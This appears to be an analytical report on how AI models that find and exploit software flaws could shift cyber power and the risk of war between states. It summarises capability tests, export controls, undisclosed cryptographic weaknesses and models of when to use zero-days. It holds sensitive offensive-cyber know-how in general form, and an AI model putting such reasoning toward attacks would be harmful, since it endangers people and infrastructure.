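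Anthropic made the model available to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them free use worth up to $100 million so they could find and repair their own flaws first. It was also discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. On 6 October it widened access to its strongest models, with three tiers that security professionals could apply for.

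Repairs were much slower than discovery, and on the day of the announcement over 99% of the flaws still had no patch. Anthropic paid outside experts to check each serious report before it went to the software's maintainers, many of whom would otherwise have had more reports than they could handle. The experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports they reviewed. Anthropic promised to publish the details of each flaw within 135 days of reporting it.

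For a few months, then, one company probably knew of more serious unpatched flaws than most intelligence services. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official responsible for cyber policy, describes success in cyberspace as a race between attackers who know of a flaw and defenders who must find it, fix it and distribute the fix. If only the attacker knows, he says, "it's pretty open season". Anthropic chose to help the defenders. Adversaries of the United States use much of the same software, so the repairs protected them too.

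### How quickly the ability spread

OpenAI, another American company, was the first to catch up, releasing GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts both models among the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute has seen. It also finds that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. But the open-weight models' scores matched those of closed models from before Mythos, so this does not show how long they would take to match Mythos.

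A first answer came in July, when the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. One test was an attack on a simulated company network, in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, and scored how far it got towards an exploit. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

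| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Score on exploit test | Full exploits, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 11 | 24% | not given |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 17 | 32% | 0 |
| Most cyber-capable US models | 28.5 | not given | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven. Kimi K3's success shows real ability, although the simulated network had no active defenders. But it never produced an exploit that could run any code the attacker chose, the ability that made Mythos so alarming. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The July results are consistent with that estimate, even though Kimi K3 was close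 to the best American models in general ability.

Moonshot announced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. It scored 81% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 33% for its predecessor, even though Moonshot had removed hacking material from its training, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). A similar version without that precaution scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot has a better hacking model than the one it published, so tests of open-weight models can underestimate what the Chinese government could obtain from a Chinese company.

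The price has fallen too. In AISI's tests, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. Running a model still requires hardware, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Getting that many is a serious obstacle for a criminal gang but a minor one for most governments.

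Attackers are already using such models. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. They mostly looked for simple weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, but worked faster than before, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. So the ability to carry out easy attacks quickly has spread most widely. States have also benefited. The NCSC has seen Russian hackers retrain open models for intelligence work instead of developing their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

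### From a company's lead to a state's

Anthropic's lead did not automatically give the US government the same lead. A government needs access to the model, people who can use it, and time to build it into operations. The company wants to sell its product and often to repair the flaws it finds.

A US executive order of June 2026 asked companies to give the government their top models up to 30 days before release. Compliance was voluntary, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events.

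They show that the US government can stop others from using an American model, at least for a few weeks. It is less clear that the government can use the model better than others can. A 30-day head start helps officials prepare defences, but is short for planning a major operation. Restrictions also drive customers to rivals. According to Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, Washington's unpredictable decisions about access have encouraged the use of Chinese models. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, gives the risk of export controls as one reason their security company tests open-weight models. China is also considering draft controls that would ban exports of AI that generates malicious software and restrict AI tools that find flaws.

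Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. When a company discovers a cryptographic weakness, its decision whether to publish can affect whether one state gains an advantage over others. In July 2026 Mythos and one researcher found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. Anthropic published the attack in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. No state gained an advantage, because nobody had yet deployed HAWK and everyone learned of the weakness at once.

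Late in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about other weaknesses, which they did not publish. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that these concern cryptography now in use, although US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) recounts a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause such research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

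If these weaknesses are exploitable, a government that knows the details might be able to read messages its rivals believe are secure. But US officials have urged organisations to switch to newer cryptography sooner, which would remove both the danger and the advantage. Rivals may find the same weaknesses in the meantime. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser warns that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026).

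### Whether the gaps will last

One reason to expect short leads is that AI models can be copied. A company can train its model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. In July the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were doing this without permission, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Theft would be even faster, because a model is a set of files. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on a single hard drive. In cyber operations, patching also shortens leads, since it can make a state's best zero-days useless even if its rivals learn nothing.

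These methods are better for catching up than for overtaking. By Mozilla's estimate, the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 15 months, but a company that mainly copies has nothing left to copy once it catches up. The lag also does not always shrink. *How far behind are open models?* found that it had been smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

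Chip controls may have a more lasting effect, because chips determine how many copies of a model a state can run. If China matched the best American model tomorrow, the United States could still have several times as many copies searching for flaws or planning operations. Stolen model files would not close that gap, and building enough chip factories and data centres would take years. More chips have not yet produced a longer lead in models, however. The American share of new AI computing power has risen while AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber ability has fallen.

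AI that speeds up AI research could also widen the gap. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and AI doubles the speed of its research. If its rival continues at the old speed, the rival will be 18 months behind after a year. If the rival gets the same boost six months after the leader, it will still be six months behind, but the capability gap will have doubled because both now make twice as much progress each month.

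A company that keeps its best AI model to itself can pull further ahead, because releasing the model would speed up its rivals' research. Secrecy would also make the gap harder for other governments to see. For now, a state with a better model can expect a lead of months, some of which it would need to put the model to use. A cautious government might decide that this is too short to be worth a war, but one that already wanted to attack might hurry to do so before the lead ended.

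## What superiority in cyberspace does and does not give a state

A government that is a few months ahead in finding software flaws can use its lead to read a rival's messages, damage its machinery or blind its radar before an air raid. It will find it harder to win concessions by threatening to do these things, or to defeat a rival by hacking alone. Sceptics argue that cyber operations mostly add to the power a state already has, while other writers argue that modern societies depend so heavily on computers that even a weak state could cause mass destruction through them. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, largely agree with the sceptics. They point out that the attackers who damaged Iran's nuclear plant and cut off electricity in Ukraine were stronger states that had cautiously probed weaker ones for years, and that they held back even then. Most of the aggression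 that a cyber lead makes possible is therefore sabotage and disruption.

### An advantage that is hard to show

A nuclear power can display its missiles because rivals cannot stop them even if they know about them. A state that reveals a cyber advantage, however, may lose it, so Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber operations are good for winning a fight but bad for warning an opponent not to start one. A cyber lead therefore helps a state coerce others less than its potential for damage would suggest.

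The state could make a vague threat instead, but the target would have little reason to believe it. A small attack with a hint of a larger one would prove only that the state had got into the target's network once, and the target would search for other intrusions. A target that gives in also cannot easily check that the intruder has left its network. The state therefore gets more from its advantage by using it than by threatening to use it, and its main decision is when to do so.

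### When to use an advantage that will not last

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models a state that has one tool for getting into a rival's system and decides each year whether to use it. The stakes change from year to year. In the simplest version, they equal the roll of a six-sided die, and the state knows this year's roll but not the next. If it uses the tool, it gains that year's stakes.

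Two probabilities describe the tool. Its persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the state leaves it unused. Its stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the state uses it now. The state sets a threshold and uses the tool whenever the stakes are at least that high. A high threshold saves the tool for important occasions, but the rival may repair the flaw before one comes. If q is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G is their average when they do, and w is the value today of a gain of 1 next year, the tool is worth

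V = qG / (1 − wP + qw(P − S))

The top of the fraction is the average gain in a year when the tool works. The bottom is larger, and the tool's value therefore lower, if the tool expires quickly or if using it tends to reveal it. Suppose w is 0.9, persistence is 80% and stealth is 40%. A state that acts whenever the stakes are 3 or more does so in two years out of three and gains 4.5 each time on average, so the tool is worth 3 / 0.52, or about 5.8. If the state waited for stakes of 6, the tool would be worth only 2.9.

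Axelrod and Iliev vary persistence while keeping stealth at half of it, with these results:

| Chance that the tool survives a year unused | Lowest stakes worth using it for | Value of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 4.1 |
| 60% | 2 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 3 | 6.5 |
| 100% | 4 | 7.7 |

A state should therefore act at once, even for small stakes, if its tool will probably expire soon. Greater stealth also encourages early use, because the tool is more likely to remain usable afterward. With persistence at 80%, the state should wait for stakes of at least 3 if stealth is 10%, but act every year if stealth is 70%. The best tools to save are those that would last for years unused but fail after a single attack. A state should also wait longer when a few events matter far more than the rest. If the six possible stakes were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, a state with the tool in the worked example should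 act in half of all years instead of two-thirds.

Axelrod and Iliev apply this model to the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which they attribute to Iran. The attack reached 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and cleaned up within four days. Mistakes in the program suggest that its makers were in a hurry. Axelrod and Iliev presume that the stakes seemed high to Iran's leaders, who wanted to show that they were not passive after the sabotage of their nuclear plant. The attack fits the model, but almost any attack would, because outsiders do not know how high the attacker thought the stakes were. The model is more useful for working out incentives than for predicting particular attacks.

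The model also treats the stakes as something the state cannot influence. It therefore leaves out the possibility that a government afraid of losing its best tool would provoke a confrontation to use it.

### Confidence on both sides

A secret advantage can also prevent a settlement. Suppose A and B in the bargaining example are equally strong, but A secretly breaks into B's air-defence network and now expects to win 90% of the time, so it accepts nothing below 80 out of 100. B still believes the odds are even, so it gives up at most 60. A could persuade B to offer more by revealing the intrusion, but B would then shut A out and the odds would be even again. The undisclosed weaknesses in cryptography that American companies found in late 2026 could create this kind of advantage for any government able to exploit them.

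Gartzke and Lindsay think the danger is greatest when the target is a nuclear arsenal. Leaders control nuclear weapons through warning sensors, command centres and communication links, and an intruder might blind the sensors or block an order to launch. A victim that did not know about the intrusion would go on threatening retaliation it could no longer carry out. In a crisis, neither side would back down, because the attacker would think itself safe and the victim would think its threat still worked.

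Earlier writers worried more about a victim that discovers the intrusion and fires its missiles while it still can. Gartzke and Lindsay accept this possibility but note that the victim might instead compromise, having learned that the balance had moved against it. They consider an undetected intrusion more dangerous because neither side then has a reason to back down.

Gartzke and Lindsay cite CANOPY WING, an alleged American Cold War programme known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. It reportedly included plans to jam Soviet communications just before an attack and to send submarines false orders in computer-simulated voices. They reason that these measures would have been pointless without a strike to destroy the Soviet weapons, because the Soviet Union would have restored its communications and expected an attack. The measures would also have worked only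 once. Such an advantage is of little use except for starting a nuclear war, and few governments would want to stake their country on an intrusion they could never fully test.

### The most connected state is the most exposed

Armed forces that link their sensors, commanders and weapons through computers can fight faster and more accurately, but they also depend on more systems that an enemy could attack. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider calls this the capability-vulnerability paradox. This dependence gives a weaker rival a reason to attack the networks at the start of a war, and the Pentagon's Maven system would be an obvious target. It also gives the stronger state a reason to act first, while its networks still work.

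Schneider (2026) argues that the danger of escalation depends on how a state arranges its nuclear command network. A network that sends most information or orders through a few central points is efficient, but it gives an enemy an incentive to escalate deliberately, because the enemy can hope to disable the network by attacking those points. Complicated networks that also serve other purposes are more likely to cause accidental escalation, for example when an intruder disrupts something it did not mean to touch.

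A state's own exposure to cyberattacks also limits how it can use its skill at attacking. The United States could probably do more damage to the computers of a poor, isolated country than that country could do in return, but the poor country may have few computers that matter, while American hospitals, banks and power companies have many. A state can therefore be much better at attacking than its opponent and still have more to lose from an exchange of cyberattacks.

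### Attack and defence as an auction

*Strategic Cyberwarfare*, by the economists Lillethun and Sharma (2024), presents a model that includes exposure, skill and stakes. The model resembles an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid but only the highest bidder wins. An attacker and a defender each decide, without seeing the other's choice, how much to spend on attacking or defending a group of connected computer systems. The attacker gets in if it spends more, and neither side gets its money back.

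How much each side is willing to invest depends on its "effective value". For the attacker, this is the benefit of getting in divided by the attacker's cost per unit of investment. For the defender, it is the loss from an intrusion divided by both the defender's unit cost and the number of separate ways into the systems, because the defender must guard every way in and the attacker needs only one.

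Neither side can afford to be predictable, because its opponent could then invest just a little more, or save its money. Each therefore chooses its investment at random. The side with the lower effective value sometimes invests nothing at all, with a probability equal to the higher value minus the lower, divided by the higher. Otherwise it invests some amount between zero and its own effective value, with every amount equally likely. The side with the higher value always invests, and chooses from the same range. With only one way in, this gives:

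| Higher effective value | Lower effective value | Chance that the lower side stays out | Average investment by both sides together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 80% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 3.8 |
| 10 | 9 | 10% | 8.6 |

Conflict is thus most intense when the two sides are nearly equal. A large gap makes it less intense, but not necessarily less harmful. If the defender's value is 10 and the attacker's is 2, the attacker gets in only 10% of the time. If the values are reversed, the defender usually gives up and the attacker gets in 90% of the time. When both sides invest little, the defender may therefore be either safe or helpless.

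Two countries can be nearly equal in this model without being equally skilled. Suppose a large country would lose 20 from an intrusion that is worth 5 to a small one, and that unit costs are 1 for both. With a single way in, the small country stays out 75% of the time. With four ways in, the large country's effective value drops to 5, the same as the small country's, and the small country never stays out. Lillethun and Sharma think the defender usually has the higher value when the stakes are very high, as with power grids or state secrets. The two values then move closer together if the unit cost of attacking falls faster than that of defending. They think this could explain the growth of cyber conflict and the willingness of smaller, less advanced countries to take on the United States.

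An intruder can take everything at once or stay hidden in a few systems. A state preparing for a possible war tends to stay hidden so that it can do damage later. The defender can be worse off with this patient intruder than with a destructive one, because a large attack is easier to discover and stop.

Lillethun and Sharma's model explains how intense cyber conflict is, but not how wars break out. It treats cyber conflict as continuous and leaves out armies and any retaliation outside the network. A state that is safe in the model because its defences are much better might still be invaded.

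### Which states attack

Records of past cyberattacks offer some evidence on whether stronger states attack more. In *Capabilities and Conflict in the Cyber Domain*, Craig (2020) collected data on 194 states from 2000 to 2017. He measured their underlying skill by publications in computer science and medals in international mathematics and programming contests for school students. He also recorded when each state set up a military unit to operate in other people's networks. He compared these measures with known cyber incidents between pairs of rival states up to 2016.

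A state's relative skill told him almost nothing. States attacked a more skilled rival in 4.0% of the years studied and a less skilled one in 3.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. Military units were a much better guide:

| Who had a military cyber unit | Cases (one potential attacker in one year) | Cases with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 2,656 | 0.2% |
| Only the potential target | 601 | 2.0% |
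| Only the potential attacker | 601 | 5.5% |
| Both states | 460 | 15.7% |

States with a unit launched attacks in 9.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for states without one. The link remained after Craig controlled for earlier military disputes, democracy and great-power status. With these factors held at average levels, the chance of a cyber incident between two rivals in a given year was less than 2% if neither had a unit, about 7% if one did and 9% if both did. Having a unit did not protect a state from being attacked. Highly skilled states were attacked more often, which Craig attributes to their having more worth stealing. Democracies started fewer incidents.

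Craig concludes that having the capability matters but being ahead does not, which is evidence, though not decisive, against the idea that a gap in itself encourages cyberattacks. Contest medals are a crude measure of how well a government can hack, so a real gap in ability might still matter. States may also create cyber units because they already plan to attack. Craig compared each year's incidents with the units that existed the year before, which rules out units created in response to an incident but not units created in preparation for one. The most skilled attackers may also be missing from the record because nobody caught them.

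As far as anyone knows, most rival states left each other alone in cyberspace. Valeriano and Maness (2014), in *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11*, found 110 incidents, grouped into 45 disputes, among only 20 of 126 pairs of active rivals. The attacks were also mild. In a later version of their data, used by Craig, only 15 of 266 incidents involved destroying or trying to destroy an important network, and none killed anyone. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF (2016) objects that a study of rival states misses much of cyber conflict, because criminals, companies and other private groups are often more important there than governments. This is a fair criticism if the data are meant to cover all hacking, but it matters less when the question is about aggression between states.

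### A secret weapon in a nuclear crisis

These records contain no known case in which a state disabled a rival's nuclear forces through its computers. To find out how people might behave if they had that ability, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. The players included soldiers, officials, academics and students, and most were senior professionals. Each team acted as the cabinet of a country facing an equally strong, nuclear-armed neighbour.

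The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four situations. Some teams had an exploit that would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons, though nobody knew for how long. Some learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. Some had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and the rest had neither. Each team wrote a plan for each of two crises. In the first, the neighbour stirred up a revolt and claimed a border region. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

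| What the team had | Nuclear alert in the first crisis | Nuclear attack in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, only teams with the exploit did, and those with a one-sided advantage did so most often. Fear did not lead vulnerable teams to strike early. Many of their players said the vulnerability made them more cautious because they doubted their weapons would work. But some took a different risk by letting lower-ranking commanders or automatic systems launch nuclear weapons if the central network failed.

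Players trusted the exploit much more than the instructions justified. In the second crisis, 82% of the teams that only had the exploit used it, as did 92% of the teams that had it and were also vulnerable. More than 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. The exploit also encouraged other attacks. Of 43 teams that described a campaign to disable the neighbour's nuclear weapons, 19 combined the exploit with attacks by other means, such as air strikes, and only four planned attacks by other means without any exploit. Schneider and colleagues connect this with Gartzke and Lindsay's argument that a state with a short-lived cyber advantage has reason to back it up with other military threats before the advantage disappears.

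Of the cyber conflict studies discussed here, this one comes closest to directly testing whether a gap tempts the side that is ahead. It supports that idea but gives little support to the idea that vulnerability leads to an early nuclear strike. The groups were small, though, averaging about 29 teams, so 21% is about six teams. The teams never faced a live opponent, and no lives were at stake. The researchers deliberately made the exploit much stronger than any a real government is likely to have, to see whether cyber weapons would matter even in the most favourable case. Because the neighbour had already invaded, the game is better evidence of how an advantage affects the conduct of a crisis than of whether it would lead a state to start one.

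### Why cyberattacks have rarely escalated

Outside wargames, cyberattacks have not led to wars. Beckerman (2022), in *Is there a cyber security dilemma?*, knew of no case in which one state's cyberattack on another had escalated into physical fighting. The attack on Saudi Aramco did not, even though Saudi Arabia and Iran were bitter rivals. A paper from the Cato Institute, a US think tank, finds that attacks between 2000 and 2016 neither provoked further attacks nor deterred them. In early results from Valeriano and Maness, reported by Duck of Minerva, cyber incidents as a whole had no clear effect on relations between rivals, although attacks that flooded websites with traffic made relations worse.

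Leaders may use cyberattacks to avoid violence, which Healey and Jervis (2020) call a pressure release in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*. They describe how, after Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes on Iran because they might have killed about 150 people. He approved a cyberattack instead, and Iran did not respond with violence. Cyberattacks are often secret and temporary and seldom kill anyone, so governments find it easier to leave them unanswered.

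Beckerman also argues that states usually build up their forces in response to a rival's, but a cyberattack does not reveal the attacker's intentions or the full extent of its abilities, so the victim does not know what to match. She therefore rejects the idea of a cyber arms race. Craig's data fit this poorly, since the number of states with military cyber units rose from 26 in 2010 to 63 in 2017, and states in more threatening surroundings were more likely to have one. But an arms race may still be less likely to end in war if states cannot measure each other's arms. Beckerman makes one exception to her reassuring conclusion, warning that attacks on a foreign leader's political survival could be unexpectedly provocative.

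Healey and Jervis accept the record of restraint but doubt that it would last through a severe crisis. If leaders already think war is likely, they have reason to use their cyber tools early, because the tools work best by surprise and may soon stop working. An attack that would have relieved tension in calmer times could then start the war or speed it up. They also note that governments have become steadily bolder, and that attacks that seemed risky twenty years earlier are now routine.

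The model by Axelrod and Iliev gives some support to this warning. It implies that states should save tools that stay usable for a long time but work only once for the highest stakes, so mild attacks in peacetime reveal little about what they are holding back. The data are good evidence that a cyber lead seldom turns an ordinary dispute into a war, but weak evidence about a crisis in which war already seems close, because the years they cover contain no war between major powers.

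### What AI could change

All these data come from before AI models could do much hacking. AI affects several of the conditions behind the findings, though not all in the same direction. One of these conditions is how long an unused flaw stays secret. Axelrod and Iliev cite research on hundreds of flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, which found that only 3–5% were independently rediscovered within three years. At that rate, a government could keep such a flaw for years with little risk, but models like Mythos make doing so much less safe.

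Axelrod and Iliev expected a growing market for zero-days to have the same effect. More searching makes tools expire sooner, so states should use them sooner and for less important purposes. In their example, if the chance of a tool surviving a year unused fell from 90% to 30%, the state should go from acting in two years out of three to acting every year. But each tool would also be worth about 40% less. AI could therefore lead to more frequent sabotage while leaving states with smaller stockpiles for a war. Slow patching would weaken this effect, because a reported flaw remains useful until the victim installs the patch. If AI instead mainly helped defenders notice intrusions, tools would be less likely to survive their first use, and states would have more reason to save them.

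AI also lets attackers use fewer resources. In the model by Lillethun and Sharma, this narrows the gap between a weak attacker and a strong defender and makes conflict more intense, unless the resources needed for defence fall just as fast. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain reported in the autumn of 2026 is consistent with that. If the defender is already outmatched, the same change would make conflict less intense, because the defender would give up more often.

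Some reasons for restraint would remain, since an attack that erases data kills nobody, whether a person or an AI wrote the program. But Healey and Jervis mention another obstacle to escalation: governments often have no suitable tool ready when a crisis begins. Finding a way into a particular network used to take months or years. Mythos can write some exploits overnight, although a well-defended military network would be much harder to enter. If models learn to break into those networks too, leaders in a crisis will have an option they used to lack, at the moment when Healey and Jervis think it is most dangerous.

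AI may also become one of the attacker's targets. In the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026), Schneider warns about the growing entanglement of AI with the networks that armed forces use for intelligence and surveillance. A state that relied on AI to watch for missiles and choose targets might be far stronger than its rivals while the system worked, but it might also have good reason to fear any sign of an intrusion.

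## How cheaper force changes the decision to attack

A state that is almost certain to win a war has little to gain from better odds, but it may gain a lot if the war becomes cheaper. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100. A already holds 90 of it and has a 95% chance of winning a war that would cost it 10. In the bargaining model, war is worth 85 to A, less than the 90 it holds, so A has no reason to attack. Even certain victory would be worth only 90, so better odds alone could not give it one.

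Suppose that cyber tools and autonomous weapons cut A's cost of war from 10 to 2. War is now worth 93 to A, 3 more than the 90 it already has. A becomes a challenger, although its chance of winning is still 95%.

B could prevent the war by giving A another 3. But cheaper war also leaves less room for a settlement, especially if B's cost falls too:

| A's cost of war | B's cost of war | Least that A accepts | Most that B gives up |
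|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 85 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 93 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 93 | 97 |

When fewer divisions are acceptable to both sides, smaller disagreements about who would win can cause a war. If A's cost of war falls to 2, no division can satisfy both sides once B believes its chance of winning is above 17%, down from 25% before. A leader's private motives also become more dangerous, because the personal gain needed to make A's leader prefer war to B's complete surrender falls from 15 to 7.

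New weapons can weaken several reasons not to attack. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, note that armed drones keep the attacker's pilots out of danger and usually kill fewer civilians than less accurate weapons. Drones also reduce the need for foreign bases, and so for allies who want something in return.

The example assumes that the territory is worth as much to A as before. Gartzke (2019, *Blood and robots*) argues that the economic development that lets countries build advanced armed forces also makes land less valuable to them, because they can buy what they need more cheaply than they can conquer it. If the cost of war and the value of the territory fell by the same proportion, A would be no more tempted to attack than before.

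### A cyberattack before a conventional war

A cyberattack can also lower the cost of the war that follows it. *Cyber Technology and the Arms Race* (Kanniainen, 2018) models two countries that want the same prize. Each decides how much to spend on conventional weapons and on a cyber programme, then learns whether its own programme has succeeded, but not whether its rival's has. A country with a successful programme can launch a cyberattack that destroys part of the other's military strength, and a conventional war follows.

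If country A spends x on conventional weapons and country B spends y, A's chance of winning without a cyberattack is x/(x + y). A country that spends three times as much as its rival therefore wins 75% of the time. If a cyberattack destroys a share d of B's forces, A's chance of winning rises to x/(x + (1 − d)y). The attack also reduces A's losses, because each country's losses depend on the strength of the forces it faces.

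Suppose the two countries have spent equally on weapons, and A's losses are proportional to the forces it faces and would be 20 without a cyberattack:

| Share of B's forces destroyed | A's chance of winning | A's losses in the war |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20 |
| 25% | 57% | 15 |
| 50% | 67% | 10 |
| 75% | 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 91% | 2 |

Destroying the first half of B's forces adds 17 percentage points to A's chance of winning, and destroying the second half would add another 33. A country that expects to be ahead therefore has a strong incentive to build a large cyber programme. If the programme could destroy all of its rival's forces, the country would need only a tiny army to win.

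A one-sided cyber advantage also leads both countries to buy fewer conventional weapons, at least when war costs little compared with the prize. If the prize is worth 100, each country spends 25 when neither has cyber weapons, but about 22 when A can destroy half of B's forces. The smaller arsenals save money, but they also make war less costly to fight. Kanniainen concludes that cyber technology makes conventional war less destructive and therefore more likely.

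The secrecy of the programmes gives a successful country a reason to strike first. Suppose that countries A and B have equal weapons, that a cyberattack by either would destroy half of the other's forces, and that war would cost A 60. If A attacks and B's programme has failed, A wins two-thirds of the time, and war is worth about 7 to it. If B's programme has also succeeded, B strikes back immediately, the odds are even, and war is worth −10 to A. A therefore attacks if it thinks there is at most a 40% chance that B has succeeded. The harder the technology is to master, the safer A feels in attacking, because B has probably failed. A country would then be most tempted to attack just after a breakthrough.

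These results depend heavily on what Kanniainen leaves out. In the model, neither country can surrender, and they cannot bargain, even though A could use the threat of a cyberattack to demand a share of the prize. A country that does not fight gets nothing, so it gains by starting any war worth more than zero. If A already held half the prize and could keep it without fighting, it would not give up 50 for a war worth 7. A also knows exactly how much damage its cyberattack will do, which real governments cannot know.

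In the 2018 version, the countries fight even when war is expensive. Suppose the war costs each country three times what the other has spent on weapons. If both had spent 25, neither would want to fight. They therefore spend only 12.5, at which point war is worth exactly zero to them, and Kanniainen assumes that they fight. A revised version, Kanniainen (2019), instead has one outcome with war and one without, which the paper calls an "equilibrium of terror". Cyber capabilities still make war more likely there. The model therefore gives good support for the idea that a cyber lead makes war more attractive, but not for the idea that war will follow.

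### Robots and public support for war

Autonomous weapons reduce casualties more directly, because an army can lose machines instead of soldiers. The 2023 RAND dissertation *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* finds that three effects of these weapons would each slightly increase the incentive for American competitors to use force against a third country. In the bargaining example, better prospects raise A's chance of winning, lower economic costs reduce what A loses, and political benefits add to what A's leader gains personally.

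Better technology could also help the United States deter such an attack. The dissertation recommends that the United States improve its chances of winning and make mobilisation cheaper, instead of reducing the economic costs of fighting. If American forces could mobilise cheaply, a competitor would have more reason to believe they would defend the third country.

Robots would bring political benefits only if the public cared whether soldiers or machines did the fighting. The dissertation's survey in Russia found that robotic technology had no significant effect on support for a hypothetical military intervention. Moral arguments had the most influence. The survey does not rule out a small effect from robots, and people in an authoritarian state may hide their opinions from pollsters.

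Russia's losses in Ukraine suggest another reason why robots might not matter much to public support in Russia. The Moscow Times (2025) gives estimates of between 500,000 and 1 million irreversible losses in three and a half years. Only three in 10,000 Moscow men aged 20 to 61 had died, while men of the same age in Tyva, one of Russia's poorest regions, were 40 times more likely to die. A government gains less support at home by replacing soldiers with robots if it can recruit mainly from places with little political influence.

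Public opinion may restrain American leaders more. Walsh and Schulzke write that the pilot Scott O'Grady became a major news story in 1995 after he was shot down over Bosnia and evaded capture for six days. Few people paid attention when the United States lost a Predator drone there that summer. They also cite John Mueller's finding that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell sharply after the first losses and more slowly later. If this pattern is general, a government preserves the most support by avoiding the first few deaths.

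Walsh and Schulzke tested whether drones make Americans more willing to use force by asking people to read invented news stories. Each story described a planned attack by either drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. People who read about drones expected fewer military casualties, but about the same chance of success and of harm to civilians. They supported the attack more than those who read about ground troops did. This effect was about as large as that of other known influences, such as the likelihood of success, but Walsh and Schulzke think it is probably too small to greatly change how often wars occur.

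When the stories offered a peaceful alternative, participants wanted to try it first, whether the government planned to use drones or another weapon. Accurate weapons also created a new political risk. People who had read that an attack would be precise were more disappointed when it killed civilians than people who had expected a less accurate attack, even though the outcome was the same.

Even the modest increase in support may come from what people infer about a conflict when they read that their government has chosen drones, rather than from the drones themselves. They may infer, for example, that the conflict would be especially dangerous for ground troops. In three more experiments, McDonald and Walsh (2020, *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*) told participants that the weather had determined the choice of weapon. Participants were then no more willing to support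 an attack with drones than one with ground troops.

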